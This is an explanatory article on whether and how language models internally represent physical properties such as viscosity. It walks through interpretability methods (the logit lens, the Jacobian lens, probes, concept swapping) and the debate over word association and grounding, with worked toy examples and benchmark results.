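# How language models internally represent physical properties such as viscosity

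## Viscosity, and what it would mean for a model to represent it

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They can also answer questions about the physical world, and many of those answers depend on a property that nobody has mentioned. Interpretability research, a branch of machine learning, studies what happens inside these networks between the question and the answer. For physical questions, the issue is whether the network computes something that represents the relevant property (the hardness of a metal, the density of a block, the viscosity of a liquid) or answers from the words alone.

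When two identical open jars, one full of honey and one full of water, are tipped over, which empties last? The answer is honey, because honey is far more viscous than water. The question supplies only surface features, namely its words, their order, its format and, in other questions, its numbers. The answer is a single word that the question already contains. Viscosity would be the intermediate concept, which the answer requires but neither the question nor the answer mentions. No published work seems to trace viscosity itself through a language model layer by layer, so the honey question is an illustration and the evidence has to come from related cases.

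### The property

Viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists flowing. A flowing liquid can be modeled as a stack of thin layers that slide over one another. The shear stress, σ, is the force per unit area that drags a layer along, and the shear rate, γ̇, or velocity gradient, is the rate at which speed changes from one layer to the next. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, defines viscosity in its entry *dynamic viscosity, η* as the ratio of shear stress to shear rate in smooth, layered flow: η = σ / γ̇. The unit is the pascal-second (Pa·s), or the millipascal-second for thin liquids.

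Water has a reference viscosity of 1.0016 mPa·s at 20 °C. The equation in *New International Formulation for the Viscosity of H2O* (Huber, Perkins and colleagues, 2009) reproduces this value and gives about 0.89 mPa·s at 25 °C. *Rheology of Indian Honey* (Saxena, Panicker and Gautam, 2014) reports viscosities between 2.4 and 16.0 Pa·s at 25 °C for seven commercial brands, so these honeys were roughly 2,700 to 18,000 times as viscous as water at that temperature. Composition accounts for much of the variation between brands. In *Physicochemical and Rheological Characteristics of Monofloral Honeys*, viscosity rose exponentially as moisture fell, and thyme honey was the driest and most viscous sample.

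Temperature matters too. According to the engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia, water near room temperature loses about 3% of its viscosity per degree Celsius and oils about 5%. Honey is more sensitive still. Between 5 and 40 °C all seven of the brands that Saxena and colleagues tested followed the Arrhenius equation,

η = A₀ · exp(Eₐ / RT),

where T is the absolute temperature, R the gas constant, A₀ a constant of the material and Eₐ its activation energy, which sets how steeply viscosity falls with heat. Eₐ ran from 54 to 89 kJ/mol. Put those values into the formula and ten degrees of warming, from 25 to 35 °C, cuts the viscosity of honey by a factor of between 2 and about 3. A rule of this sort, which gives a material's response to a condition, is a constitutive law.

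Viscosity is a good test case because it comes in degrees, so researchers can test whether a model encodes how viscous a liquid is as well as whether viscosity matters at all. It also follows a measured relationship with temperature, which gives researchers something to check a model's internal representations against. Ordinary writing seldom names viscosity, and recipes and novels use words like "thick", "runny" and "slow" instead. A model may learn the concept from those words, or it may use them without forming the concept.

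The honey question is fairly easy to answer without any physics. Honey at 40 °C is still more than a thousand times as viscous as water at the same temperature, so honey is the more viscous of the two in an ordinary kitchen, and a fixed link between "honey" and "slow" always gives the right answer. A harder version compares two jars of honey, one from the refrigerator and one from a warm shelf. "Honey is slow" applies equally to both jars, so the answer depends on how temperature affects viscosity, although a model could also have learned "cold honey is slow" as a phrase.

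### From tokens to an answer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) briefly explains how one works. The model receives text as tokens, chunks of characters that may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding step then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned during training.

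These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

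The model produces its answer to the honey question at the final position of the prompt, so whatever the layers compute at the word "honey" can affect the answer only if attention carries it to that position.

Researchers mostly look for concepts in hidden states, and some evidence supports this choice. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a study of decoding language models for more reliable retrieval, trained small classifiers on several kinds of internal values and found hidden states more informative than feed-forward outputs and attention weights in almost all the models it covered. This fits the architecture, since attention weights mainly record where information comes from, while the hidden state contains the sum of what the attention and feed-forward blocks have contributed.

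How could a list of numbers contain a concept? The usual hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden state has only two entries, and that after some middle layer the vectors are (3, 4) for honey, (2, 1) for olive oil and (4, −3) for water. Let the viscosity direction be (0.6, 0.8). To read a vector along that direction, multiply the matching entries and add:

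- honey: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- olive oil: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- water: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0

The three liquids are in the right order, although neither entry represents viscosity on its own. Ranked by the first entry alone, water would be highest. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so they can have many different directions.

The same toy example shows how a concept could build up with depth. The vector at "honey" starts as (3, −1), an attention block adds (1, 1), and a feed-forward block adds (−1, 4). The residual stream goes from (3, −1) to (4, 0) to (3, 4), and its viscosity reading rises from 1 to 2.4 to 5. The unembedding can translate these unfinished vectors into vocabulary, even though the model isn't predicting a word at this point. In this example, its rows are (0.6, 0.8) for "thick", (−0.6, −0.8) for "thin", and (1, 0) for "sweet". For the starting vector, "sweet"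 scores 3 and "thick" scores 1, which softmax converts to about 87% and 12%. After the two blocks, "sweet" still scores 3, but "thick" scores 5 and gets 88%.

A lens translates a hidden state from an earlier layer into something a person can recognise, usually a ranked list of words. Some lenses, such as the Jacobian lens, first correct for the layers still to come. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) instead passes hidden states to a model's own image generator and obtains pictures of concepts that the model's answers may not mention. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as viscosity, from hidden states. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run and measures how the answer changes.

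### What "the model represents viscosity" can mean

People who disagree about whether a model represents viscosity may have different claims in mind. The weakest claim is that viscosity can be read out of the model's hidden states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this precisely. It splits the network's computation f into two stages, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ maps the input to the hidden states and f₂ maps the hidden states to the output. By this definition, the network contains a model of some aspect of the world if a simple function g, typically a linear one, maps the hidden states to that aspect. In the toy example, g is multiplication by (0.6, 0.8). The function must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could work out the viscosity from the word "honey" alone, and its success would reveal nothing about the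 network.

Even a simple g can succeed just because the input already contained the answer. Li and colleagues point to word embeddings, where a direction may correspond to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital. Counts of which words occur near each other already have a rough version of the same structure. "Honey" presumably occurs near "thick" and "drizzle", and "water" near "splash", so a direction that sorts liquids by viscosity might exist before the first layer. Li and colleagues therefore call a representation learned only when no equally simple function recovers the property from the input itself.

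*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. It predicts a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, which is a behaviour rather than a physical property, but the same logic applies. A probe on the hidden states at layer 18, before the model had generated any answer, reached an AUROC of 0.760 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A classifier using only the words of the prompt reached 0.651, and a probe on the input embeddings reached 0.567. The layers therefore seem to have added something that is harder to extract from the text alone. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the hidden-state probe starts at 0.675, not far above the text-only score.

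A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, which readability does not establish. Suppose the later layers in the toy example respond only to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the viscosity direction and tracks how often a word occurs near "splash". Water scores 5 on it and honey 0. The model then correctly answers "honey" because that word seldom occurs near "splash". A probe would still find a perfect ordering by viscosity in the same hidden states, but erasing that ordering would not change the answer. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which the hidden space divides into two parts, one containing the representation and the other containing everything the rest of the network uses.

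Showing that a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons closely followed the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron therefore influences the tone of the output, though it does not determine the next character. Partial influence of this kind is probably the most one can hope for in a general-purpose model. A single network may combine a real representation with rules of thumb, as later studies found in a model trained on the board game Othello.

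A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Many layers read from and write to the residual stream, so the property may be represented at several of them. If a researcher removes it at one layer and a later layer writes it back, the answer will stay the same even though the model depends on the property.

The most demanding claim is that the representation varies as the physics requires. If the model represents viscosity rather than a fixed value for the word "honey", a prompt about warm honey should give a lower reading than a prompt about cold honey, by roughly the right amount. If the toy readings are on a logarithmic scale from 0 for water to 5 for honey, both at 25 °C, then by the Arrhenius values above, honey at 35 °C should read about 4.4 to 4.6. This shift is small compared with the difference between honey and water, so a probe could sort liquids by name very accurately and still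 miss it.

This goes beyond Li and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a network represent the current state of the world, not the effects of acting on it. It is also at least partly independent of the other two claims. A model might store one viscosity for honey, use that value consistently, and get every question about warm honey wrong. Or its hidden states might shift systematically with temperature even though no lens reveals the word "viscosity" at any layer.

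Answers like the one about the jars have three competing explanations. The first is that the model works out the property partway through its layers and then derives the answer from it. The second is that learned links between words, numbers and typical answers are enough, and the model never works out the property. The third is that the model's physical knowledge lies in how its hidden states change when a single physical input, such as temperature, changes.

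## The view that models work out the property before the answer

The best evidence for this view is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues translated the middle layers of several Claude models into words and looked for concepts that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then replaced one such concept with another inside the model and checked whether the answer changed to match. Their concepts are mostly animals, countries and numbers, so the paper supports the view about viscosity only by analogy. A model that represents "spider" before giving a number of legs may also represent something like "thick" before answering "honey".

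### The logit lens

The simplest way to translate a middle layer into words is to apply the model's own unembedding early. This is the logit lens. If hₗ is the hidden state after layer ℓ and W is the unembedding matrix, then

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally performs just before the unembedding. The top-ranked word is the one the model would favour if all the remaining layers contributed nothing.

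The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, so that a direction that represents "thick" in the final layer also represents it in the middle layers. There is some reason to expect this, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so part of an early vector survives to the end. But a later layer can read a concept from one direction and write it to another, in which case the logit lens returns the wrong word or gibberish. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose *PatchLens* lets non-experts use the logit lens in a browser, add that the top-ranked tokens may never include information the model relies on.

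### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how the later layers transform a hidden state instead of assuming that they leave it alone.

Start with a single prompt. Let hₗ(t) be the hidden state after layer ℓ at token position t, and let z(t′) be the final hidden state at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Adding a small vector δ to hₗ(t) changes whatever the model computes from it. If δ is small enough, the change in the final state is proportional to it:

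Δz(t′) ≈ (∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)) · δ

The derivative in brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final state per unit change in each entry of the earlier state. Later positions are included because attention can carry a word's effect to any token after it.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the words that a direction generally makes more likely with the use that this particular prompt makes of it. High viscosity, for instance, favours the answer "honey" when the question is which jar empties last, and counts against it when the question is which empties first. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over the source positions, over all the positions that follow them and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text similar to a model's training data:

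Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

Effects that differ from passage to passage tend to cancel, while a steady tendency to produce the word "thick" should remain. The last step multiplies the hidden state by this average matrix and then normalises and unembeds as usual:

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

With the identity matrix in place of Jₗ, this is the logit lens again.

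An invented example with two-entry hidden states shows how the lenses can disagree. The unembedding rows are (0.6, 0.8) for "thick", (−0.6, −0.8) for "thin" and (1, 0) for "sweet", as before, and after some middle layer the hidden state at "honey" is (2, 0). Suppose the average covers only two passages, a recipe and an engineering manual. Each unit of the first entry moves the final state by (1.4, 0.2) in the recipe and by (−0.2, 1.4) in the manual, which averages to (0.6, 0.8). Each unit of the second entry moves it by (−0.8, 0.6) in both. The average Jacobian therefore turns (2, 0) into (1.2, 1.6), and the scores before normalisation are:

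| Word | Logit lens | Recipe's Jacobian alone | Manual's Jacobian alone | J-lens (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thick | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| sweet | 2.0 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| thin | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The logit lens ranks "sweet" first because the first entry happens to be the direction for "sweet" at the end of the model. The J-lens ranks "thick" first because the later layers push towards "thick" equally in both passages, but push strongly towards "sweet" in the recipe and slightly away from it in the manual. Normalisation doesn't change either ranking, since it divides both (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) by about 1.41. Softmax then gives "sweet" 60% under the logit lens and "thick" 61% under the J-lens.

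Averaging replaces many nonlinear layers with a single linear map. This would be clearly justified if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, because Stein's lemma shows that the average slope of a smooth function of Gaussian inputs equals the slope of its best linear fit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to connect the J-lens to the best possible linear readout, and characterises how the two diverge when the states are not Gaussian or the layers are not close to linear. As an extreme example, if y = x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the average slope is zero even though x determines y completely. Similarly, a direction that has strong but opposite effects in different contexts may not appear in a J-lens readout.

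Each row of the matrix W · Jₗ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the hidden states of layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. In the toy example, the vector for "thick" is (1, 0) and the vector for "sweet" is (0.6, −0.8). A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so the same hidden state can be written as many different mixtures of J-lens vectors, and a mixture is informative only if it uses few vectors. The researchers define the J-space as the set of states that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with no negative weights. The J-space never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance in the hidden states.

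### Concepts between the question and the answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears nowhere in the text, but it is among the top words in the J-lens readout in the model's middle layers.

An arithmetic prompt shows the order more clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires calculating 21 and then 42. None of the three values appeared in the lens readout through roughly the first third of the model. At the final position, 21 first ranked top at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. If the model had simply memorised the answer, there would be no obvious reason for 21 and 42 to appear in that order. Gurnee and colleagues also used activation patching, which doesn't depend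 on the lens, and found the steps at the same depths.

One of the prompts, whose answer is "red", involves a physical property. As depth increases, the J-lens readout goes from "color" to "Mars" to "red", so the name of the property appears in a middle layer, before the object and the value. This case still differs from viscosity because the value is itself the answer, whereas a question about which of two jars empties last asks for an effect of viscosity. "Mars is red" also probably appears many times in the training data, while text that says which of two jars empties last is much rarer.

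On the same prompt, the logit lens also picked up "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The researchers also tried the tuned lens, an older method that trains a separate map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward and missed the intermediate steps. On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered the concept more reliably than the other two lenses, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. Gurnee and colleagues still regard the logit lens as useful in later layers, so the evidence for intermediate concepts doesn't depend entirely on the J-lens.

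### Swapping one concept for another

"Spider" could appear in the middle layers as a by-product, without being used to produce the answer 8. The researchers test this by swapping concepts. They find the amounts of two tokens' J-lens vectors that best account for the hidden state, exchange those amounts, and leave everything outside the plane of the vectors unchanged. In the toy example, the state (2, 0) contains 2 units of "thick" and none of "sweet". After the swap, it contains 2 units of "sweet" and none of "thick", which is 2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, −1.6). The J-lens scores are then 2.0 for "sweet" and 1.2 for "thick".

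Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step factual prompts, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the model's top answer matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are large effects for an edit to two directions out of thousands. In the 30% to 46% of trials where the swap failed, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the J-lens vector may have been a poor match for its real representation.

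The model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with direct swaps of the answer, at different depths, and the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. If the vector for "ant" worked only because it contained a little of the answer 6, the swap would need no second step of reasoning, and both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

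The researchers also tested whether the model can use one concept for several purposes. They used the same edit to replace the concept "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, adds a prompt about currency, where the answer became the yuan. A learned link from "France" to "Paris" would not by itself explain why the same edit changed all four answers.

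The swap worked much less consistently on a larger set of questions. Across sixteen question types about countries, months, animals and number words, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, and the failures mostly involved concepts that were already weak in the readout. If a model represents amounts of a property such as viscosity the way it represents small numbers, the lens may be a poor tool for finding them.

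In another experiment, the researchers identified concepts without using the lens. For each unstated intermediate concept, they averaged the model's hidden states over prompts that imply it in different ways, then split the resulting direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part explained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Yet across 90 two-step prompts, swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed so that later layers could not restore them, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%. In these prompts, the small, nameable J-space part therefore accounts for most of the direction's effect on the answer.

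Researchers tested how much a model's behaviour depends on such concepts by ablation, which means deleting part of a hidden state. At every token position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Performance on translation, analogies, summaries and open trivia questions also fell sharply, while multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding the odd one out were essentially unaffected. Ablation hurt school mathematics less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the missing internal ones.

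This evidence makes the honey question a difficult case for the view that models work out the property before the answer. The question supplies both candidate answers and requires a quick comparison between them, so it seems more like the tasks where performance held up than those where it collapsed.

### The layers in which the lens works

In Sonnet 4.5, readouts make sense from about layer 38 to about layer 92. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones become predictions of the next word. Several statistics change near the same boundaries, including how sharply a readout concentrates on a few words and how long a concept stays at the top across successive tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same range and warns that earlier readouts are hard to interpret.

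The noise may arise because the first third of the model is still assembling tokens into phrases and has no concepts ready to be expressed as words. Alternatively, the concepts may already be there, but the average Jacobian can't recover them because so many nonlinear layers lie between them and the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

One of their experiments supports the first explanation, and it begins with a measurement that doesn't use the lens. They blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model's own processing therefore changes near the depth where readouts become intelligible, although this doesn't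 prove that earlier layers contain no concepts.

### Properties a model uses without naming them

A concept's absence from a readout is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. The model has to track the length of each line to break it in the right place. It did so, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions in the prompt, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for only the first letter of the count, it answered F, and the swap changed this to S. The pattern held across eleven passages.

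Line length is a measurable quantity, like viscosity, and the model evidently had access to it in all three tasks. Words for it appeared in the readout only when the task required the number itself or a further step based on it. The same was true of grammar. When the model had to supply the next word of a passage, it chose an adjective where one belonged, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the question was about parts of speech.

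The result was slightly different for a Spanish passage, where "Spanish" was in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the question was about the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So a word's presence in the readout doesn't show that it affects the answer, and the readout can also miss properties that do. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space matters for flexible tasks, in which the model must pass a result on to whatever operation the question requires, and not for well-practised ones. They say they can't yet predict which tasks will fall into each group.

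### The honey question as an illustration

The readout described here is hypothetical. The prompt is "Two identical open jars, one of honey and one of water, tip over. The jar that empties last held", and the answer is "honey". If the view is right, the readout should be unintelligible for roughly the first third of the layers. Words such as "liquid" and "pour" might follow, then "thick" or "slow", and finally "honey" as the next word. "Honey" and "water" would probably appear throughout the middle layers regardless, because the model has just processed them, so only words missing from the prompt would be informative.

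The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can show a concept's name only if that name is a single token. Whether "viscosity" qualifies depends on the tokenizer, since tokenizers divide words differently. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". If a tokenizer splits "viscosity", the lens can show only a fragment, perhaps "vis", which also begins "visit" and "visible". Gurnee and colleagues met the same problem with "photosynthesis", for which the lens's closest match was "phot".

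They propose a partial remedy, the template lens. To build the vector for a word, they have Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it, and average the model's hidden states at the point where the word would come next. If μ_w is that average, μ the average over all words and Σ the covariance of the hidden states, the vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

with λ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For "viscosity", a passage might end with "the syrup poured slowly because of its high". In their tests on concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens became much worse as the words got longer and the template lens did not. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The template lens has a fault of its own, since it sometimes jumps to the final answer in early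 layers and misses the step in between, which is exactly the step at issue here.

Everyday words for viscosity may matter more than the technical term. "Thick", "thin" and "slow" are short and common, so they are more likely than "viscosity" to have their own tokens. They are also ambiguous, because a book can be thick and a train can be slow.

### Results from other models

Everything so far comes from Anthropic's researchers working on Anthropic's models, so outside replications matter more. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens readout, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider"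 only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. This matches the order Anthropic reported, at a similar relative depth, but the result comes from one prompt, and the article reports no swap on Gemma to test causation.

Results are less favourable for GPT-2, an older and much smaller model family. In independent tests on its small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million parameters) versions, the logit lens beat the J-lens at ranking the model's own next token at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on more text did not help.

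Part of this is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. They consider this a virtue, since a lens that predicts the output well will hide the steps before it. That argument is reasonable for next-token scores but less convincing for a second GPT-2 test, in which the J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, because the J-lens is defined to include effects on later positions. On GPT-2 medium, its poor predictions seem to come partly from a few directions that the average Jacobian amplifies too much, many of which relate to punctuation and grammar. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Jₗ, which moves the J-lens back towards the logit lens, improved its next-token scores at every layer and put it slightly ahead at layer 12.

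None of the GPT-2 tests looked for an unstated intermediate concept such as "spider", so they don't contradict the main finding. But they show that the lens can't be assumed to work on one model because it works on another. A null result for "thick" in a small model would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

The honey question is now fairly easy to test. The Anthropic team has released its code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readouts for open models. solarkyle's *jspace lenses* provides lenses for five open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, each fitted on 75 to 100 prompts. Anthropic used 1,000, but on Sonnet 4.5 a J-lens fitted on only ten prompts still beat the alternatives.

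### From a favoured word to a computed property

Even if "thick" appeared in a middle layer, it might be there only because the word often accompanies "honey". The spider experiment doesn't rule this out. In that experiment, the model needs "spider", which is not in the prompt, to get from webs to legs. Because "honey" is already in the prompt, a model could activate "thick" by association and then use a different link to reach the answer.

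Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by swapping "thick" and "thin" at every position and asking two versions of the question, one about which jar empties last and one about which empties first. If the model uses thickness to work out the answer, it should treat honey as the thin liquid and water as the thick one, so the first answer should change from "honey" to "water" and the second from "water" to "honey". If "thick" merely makes the word "honey" more likely, the swap should make "honey" less likely in both versions, and the second answer should stay "water".

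Even so, the lens returns an unordered list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not reveal how the model connects them. This matters for the jars, because "thick" and "thin" would both be relevant and the answer depends on which word belongs to which liquid. Separate readouts at "honey" and "water" might recover some of these connections, but attention mixes information between positions, and by the last token the model may represent both "thick" and "thin" at once.

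A successful swap would also not show that the model represents viscosity as a physical quantity. The model could get from "honey" to "thick" to "slow" to "last" through learned word associations alone, without representing any physics. That chain would still include an intermediate concept and give the correct answer to both forms of the question. For two jars of honey at different temperatures, the J-lens might show "thicker" or "cold" for the correct jar, but it has no vector for a viscosity two or three times as high.

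## The view that models link words and numbers without the property

A sceptic can deny that a model represents viscosity even if it picks the right jar and "thick" appears in its middle layers, because word associations alone could take it from "honey" to "last". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarise this view in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, though they disagree with it. On this view, models that learn only by predicting text pick up statistical associations between linguistic forms, and have no concepts grounded in physical and social situations. Its supporters point to mistakes that people would not make, and to answers that change with minor details of the prompt.

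One can accept the claim about associations without the claim about grounding, or the reverse. The first is a hypothesis about how models compute their answers, so experiments can count against it. The second concerns what a model's words and internal states mean, and someone could deny that a model understands "viscous" even if it calculated viscosities accurately.

### What co-occurrence can explain

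Suppose, with invented counts, that in every 10,000 mentions "honey" occurs near "thick" 300 times and near "splash" 10 times. For olive oil the counts are 100 and 50, and for water 20 and 400. The logarithm of the ratio then works as a crude viscosity score:

- honey: ln(300/10) ≈ 3.4
- olive oil: ln(100/50) ≈ 0.7
- water: ln(20/400) ≈ −3.0

This score ranks the liquids correctly and is enough to answer the honey question. It contains information about viscosity, since people write "thick honey" because honey is thick. But each word has only one fixed score, so the score can't distinguish cold honey from warm, and there is no score for a liquid that nobody has written about.

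Real counts behave in much the same way. Li and colleagues point to GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, where simple linear projections of the raw co-occurrence counts came remarkably close to the finished vectors. A well-known finding is that language models' hidden states contain linear maps of places and dates. Li and colleagues argue that researchers would need to do more work to show that the models learned these maps rather than took them from the input.

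They also exclude cases in which the property is easy to recover from the output. A model that answers "How thick is honey?" has to produce a word for thickness, so finding that word in a late layer would be unsurprising. The earlier question about honey avoids this problem because its answer is the name of a liquid. A question that states two viscosities in pascal-seconds has a different weakness, since a model could compare the numbers without representing what they measure.

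### The grounding argument

The grounding argument usually starts from Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper on the symbol grounding problem. A dictionary might define "viscous" as "thick", "thick" as "not flowing easily", and "flow" in terms of liquids. A reader who had never seen or touched a liquid could keep following these definitions without learning what the words refer to. People learn this from experiences such as stirring honey and spilling water. A model trained on text has only the words, however much text it is trained on.

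*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of this argument. It separates visual concepts, such as colour and material, from embodied concepts, such as mass, temperature and hardness, which people learn by handling things. Viscosity falls somewhere between the two, because people can watch a liquid pour and feel its resistance when they stir it.

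Test scores can't disprove the strictest form of the argument, because someone who holds it can always say that a model answered correctly without understanding the answer. A weaker version, that physical experience supplies information that text lacks, can be tested. If it is true, text-only models should do worst on the properties that people learn by touch, and training on images should help.

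### The VEC benchmark

Li, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called VEC (Visual and Embodied Concepts) to test language models on material, mass, temperature and hardness. For material, a model chooses between two options, such as wood or glass for a guitar. For the other properties, it compares two objects, for example judging whether a hair dryer is heavier than a red Lego brick. The two objects in each comparison differ by enough for a person to notice, such as more than a pound in mass or more than 10 °C in temperature.

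The researchers tested ordinary language models by writing each comparison in both directions ("heavier than" and "lighter than") and counting the sentence the model gave the higher probability as its answer. The largest was OPT-175B, a text-only model from Meta with 175 billion parameters. The researchers compared these models with the text encoders of CLIP and BLIP, which learn from images paired with captions. For a fairer comparison, they also trained small models from scratch on the same captions, with and without the images.

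| Model | Material | Mass | Temperature | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, text only | 85% | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| Small model, captions only | 81% | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| Small CLIP, same captions with images | 63% | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| BLIP, captions with images | 81% | 84% | 75% | 57% |

Guessing would score 50%. Text-only models did well on material and badly on everything that people learn by handling objects, as the testable version of the grounding argument predicts. The comparison between the two small models is the most informative because both were trained on the same captions. The one also trained on images did better on all three embodied properties.

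Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the high scores on material to co-occurrence. Colours and materials often appear in text beside the objects that have them, as in "red apples". People have much less reason to write that a toaster is heavier than a wooden spoon.

The mass result is less clear than it looks. Random guessing on 654 comparisons would make a model's score vary by about two percentage points from one wording to the next, but OPT-175B's score varied by only 0.24 points, and the smallest OPT model scored exactly 50% with every wording. More likely, the models nearly always gave the higher probability to the same relation word, perhaps "heavier", whatever the objects were. If so, the scoring method could have hidden some knowledge of mass. Sixteen worked examples improved OPT-175B's results, but the results were still below those of the best image-trained models without examples.

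The image-trained model CLIP had an advantage, because the researchers reported its results for whichever adjective worked best. Some adjectives worked poorly because they were ambiguous. "A photo of a hard object" mostly matched pictures of difficult study material, and "light-weight" matched light bulbs. "Thick" could cause similar trouble in a test of viscosity. The VEC results also come from models much weaker than today's.

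### What text alone can recover

The main reply to the grounding argument is that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text records many of those relations. Orange resembles red more than it resembles blue, and a model could learn this from text without seeing any of the colours. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues used colour as a test case in 2021. Li and colleagues cite their work as an example of research on representations of perceptual spaces.

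Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a much wider range of concepts with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model must supply the word for a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Meta's Llama 3 70B produced the exact word for 80% of descriptions after one worked example and 89% after 24.

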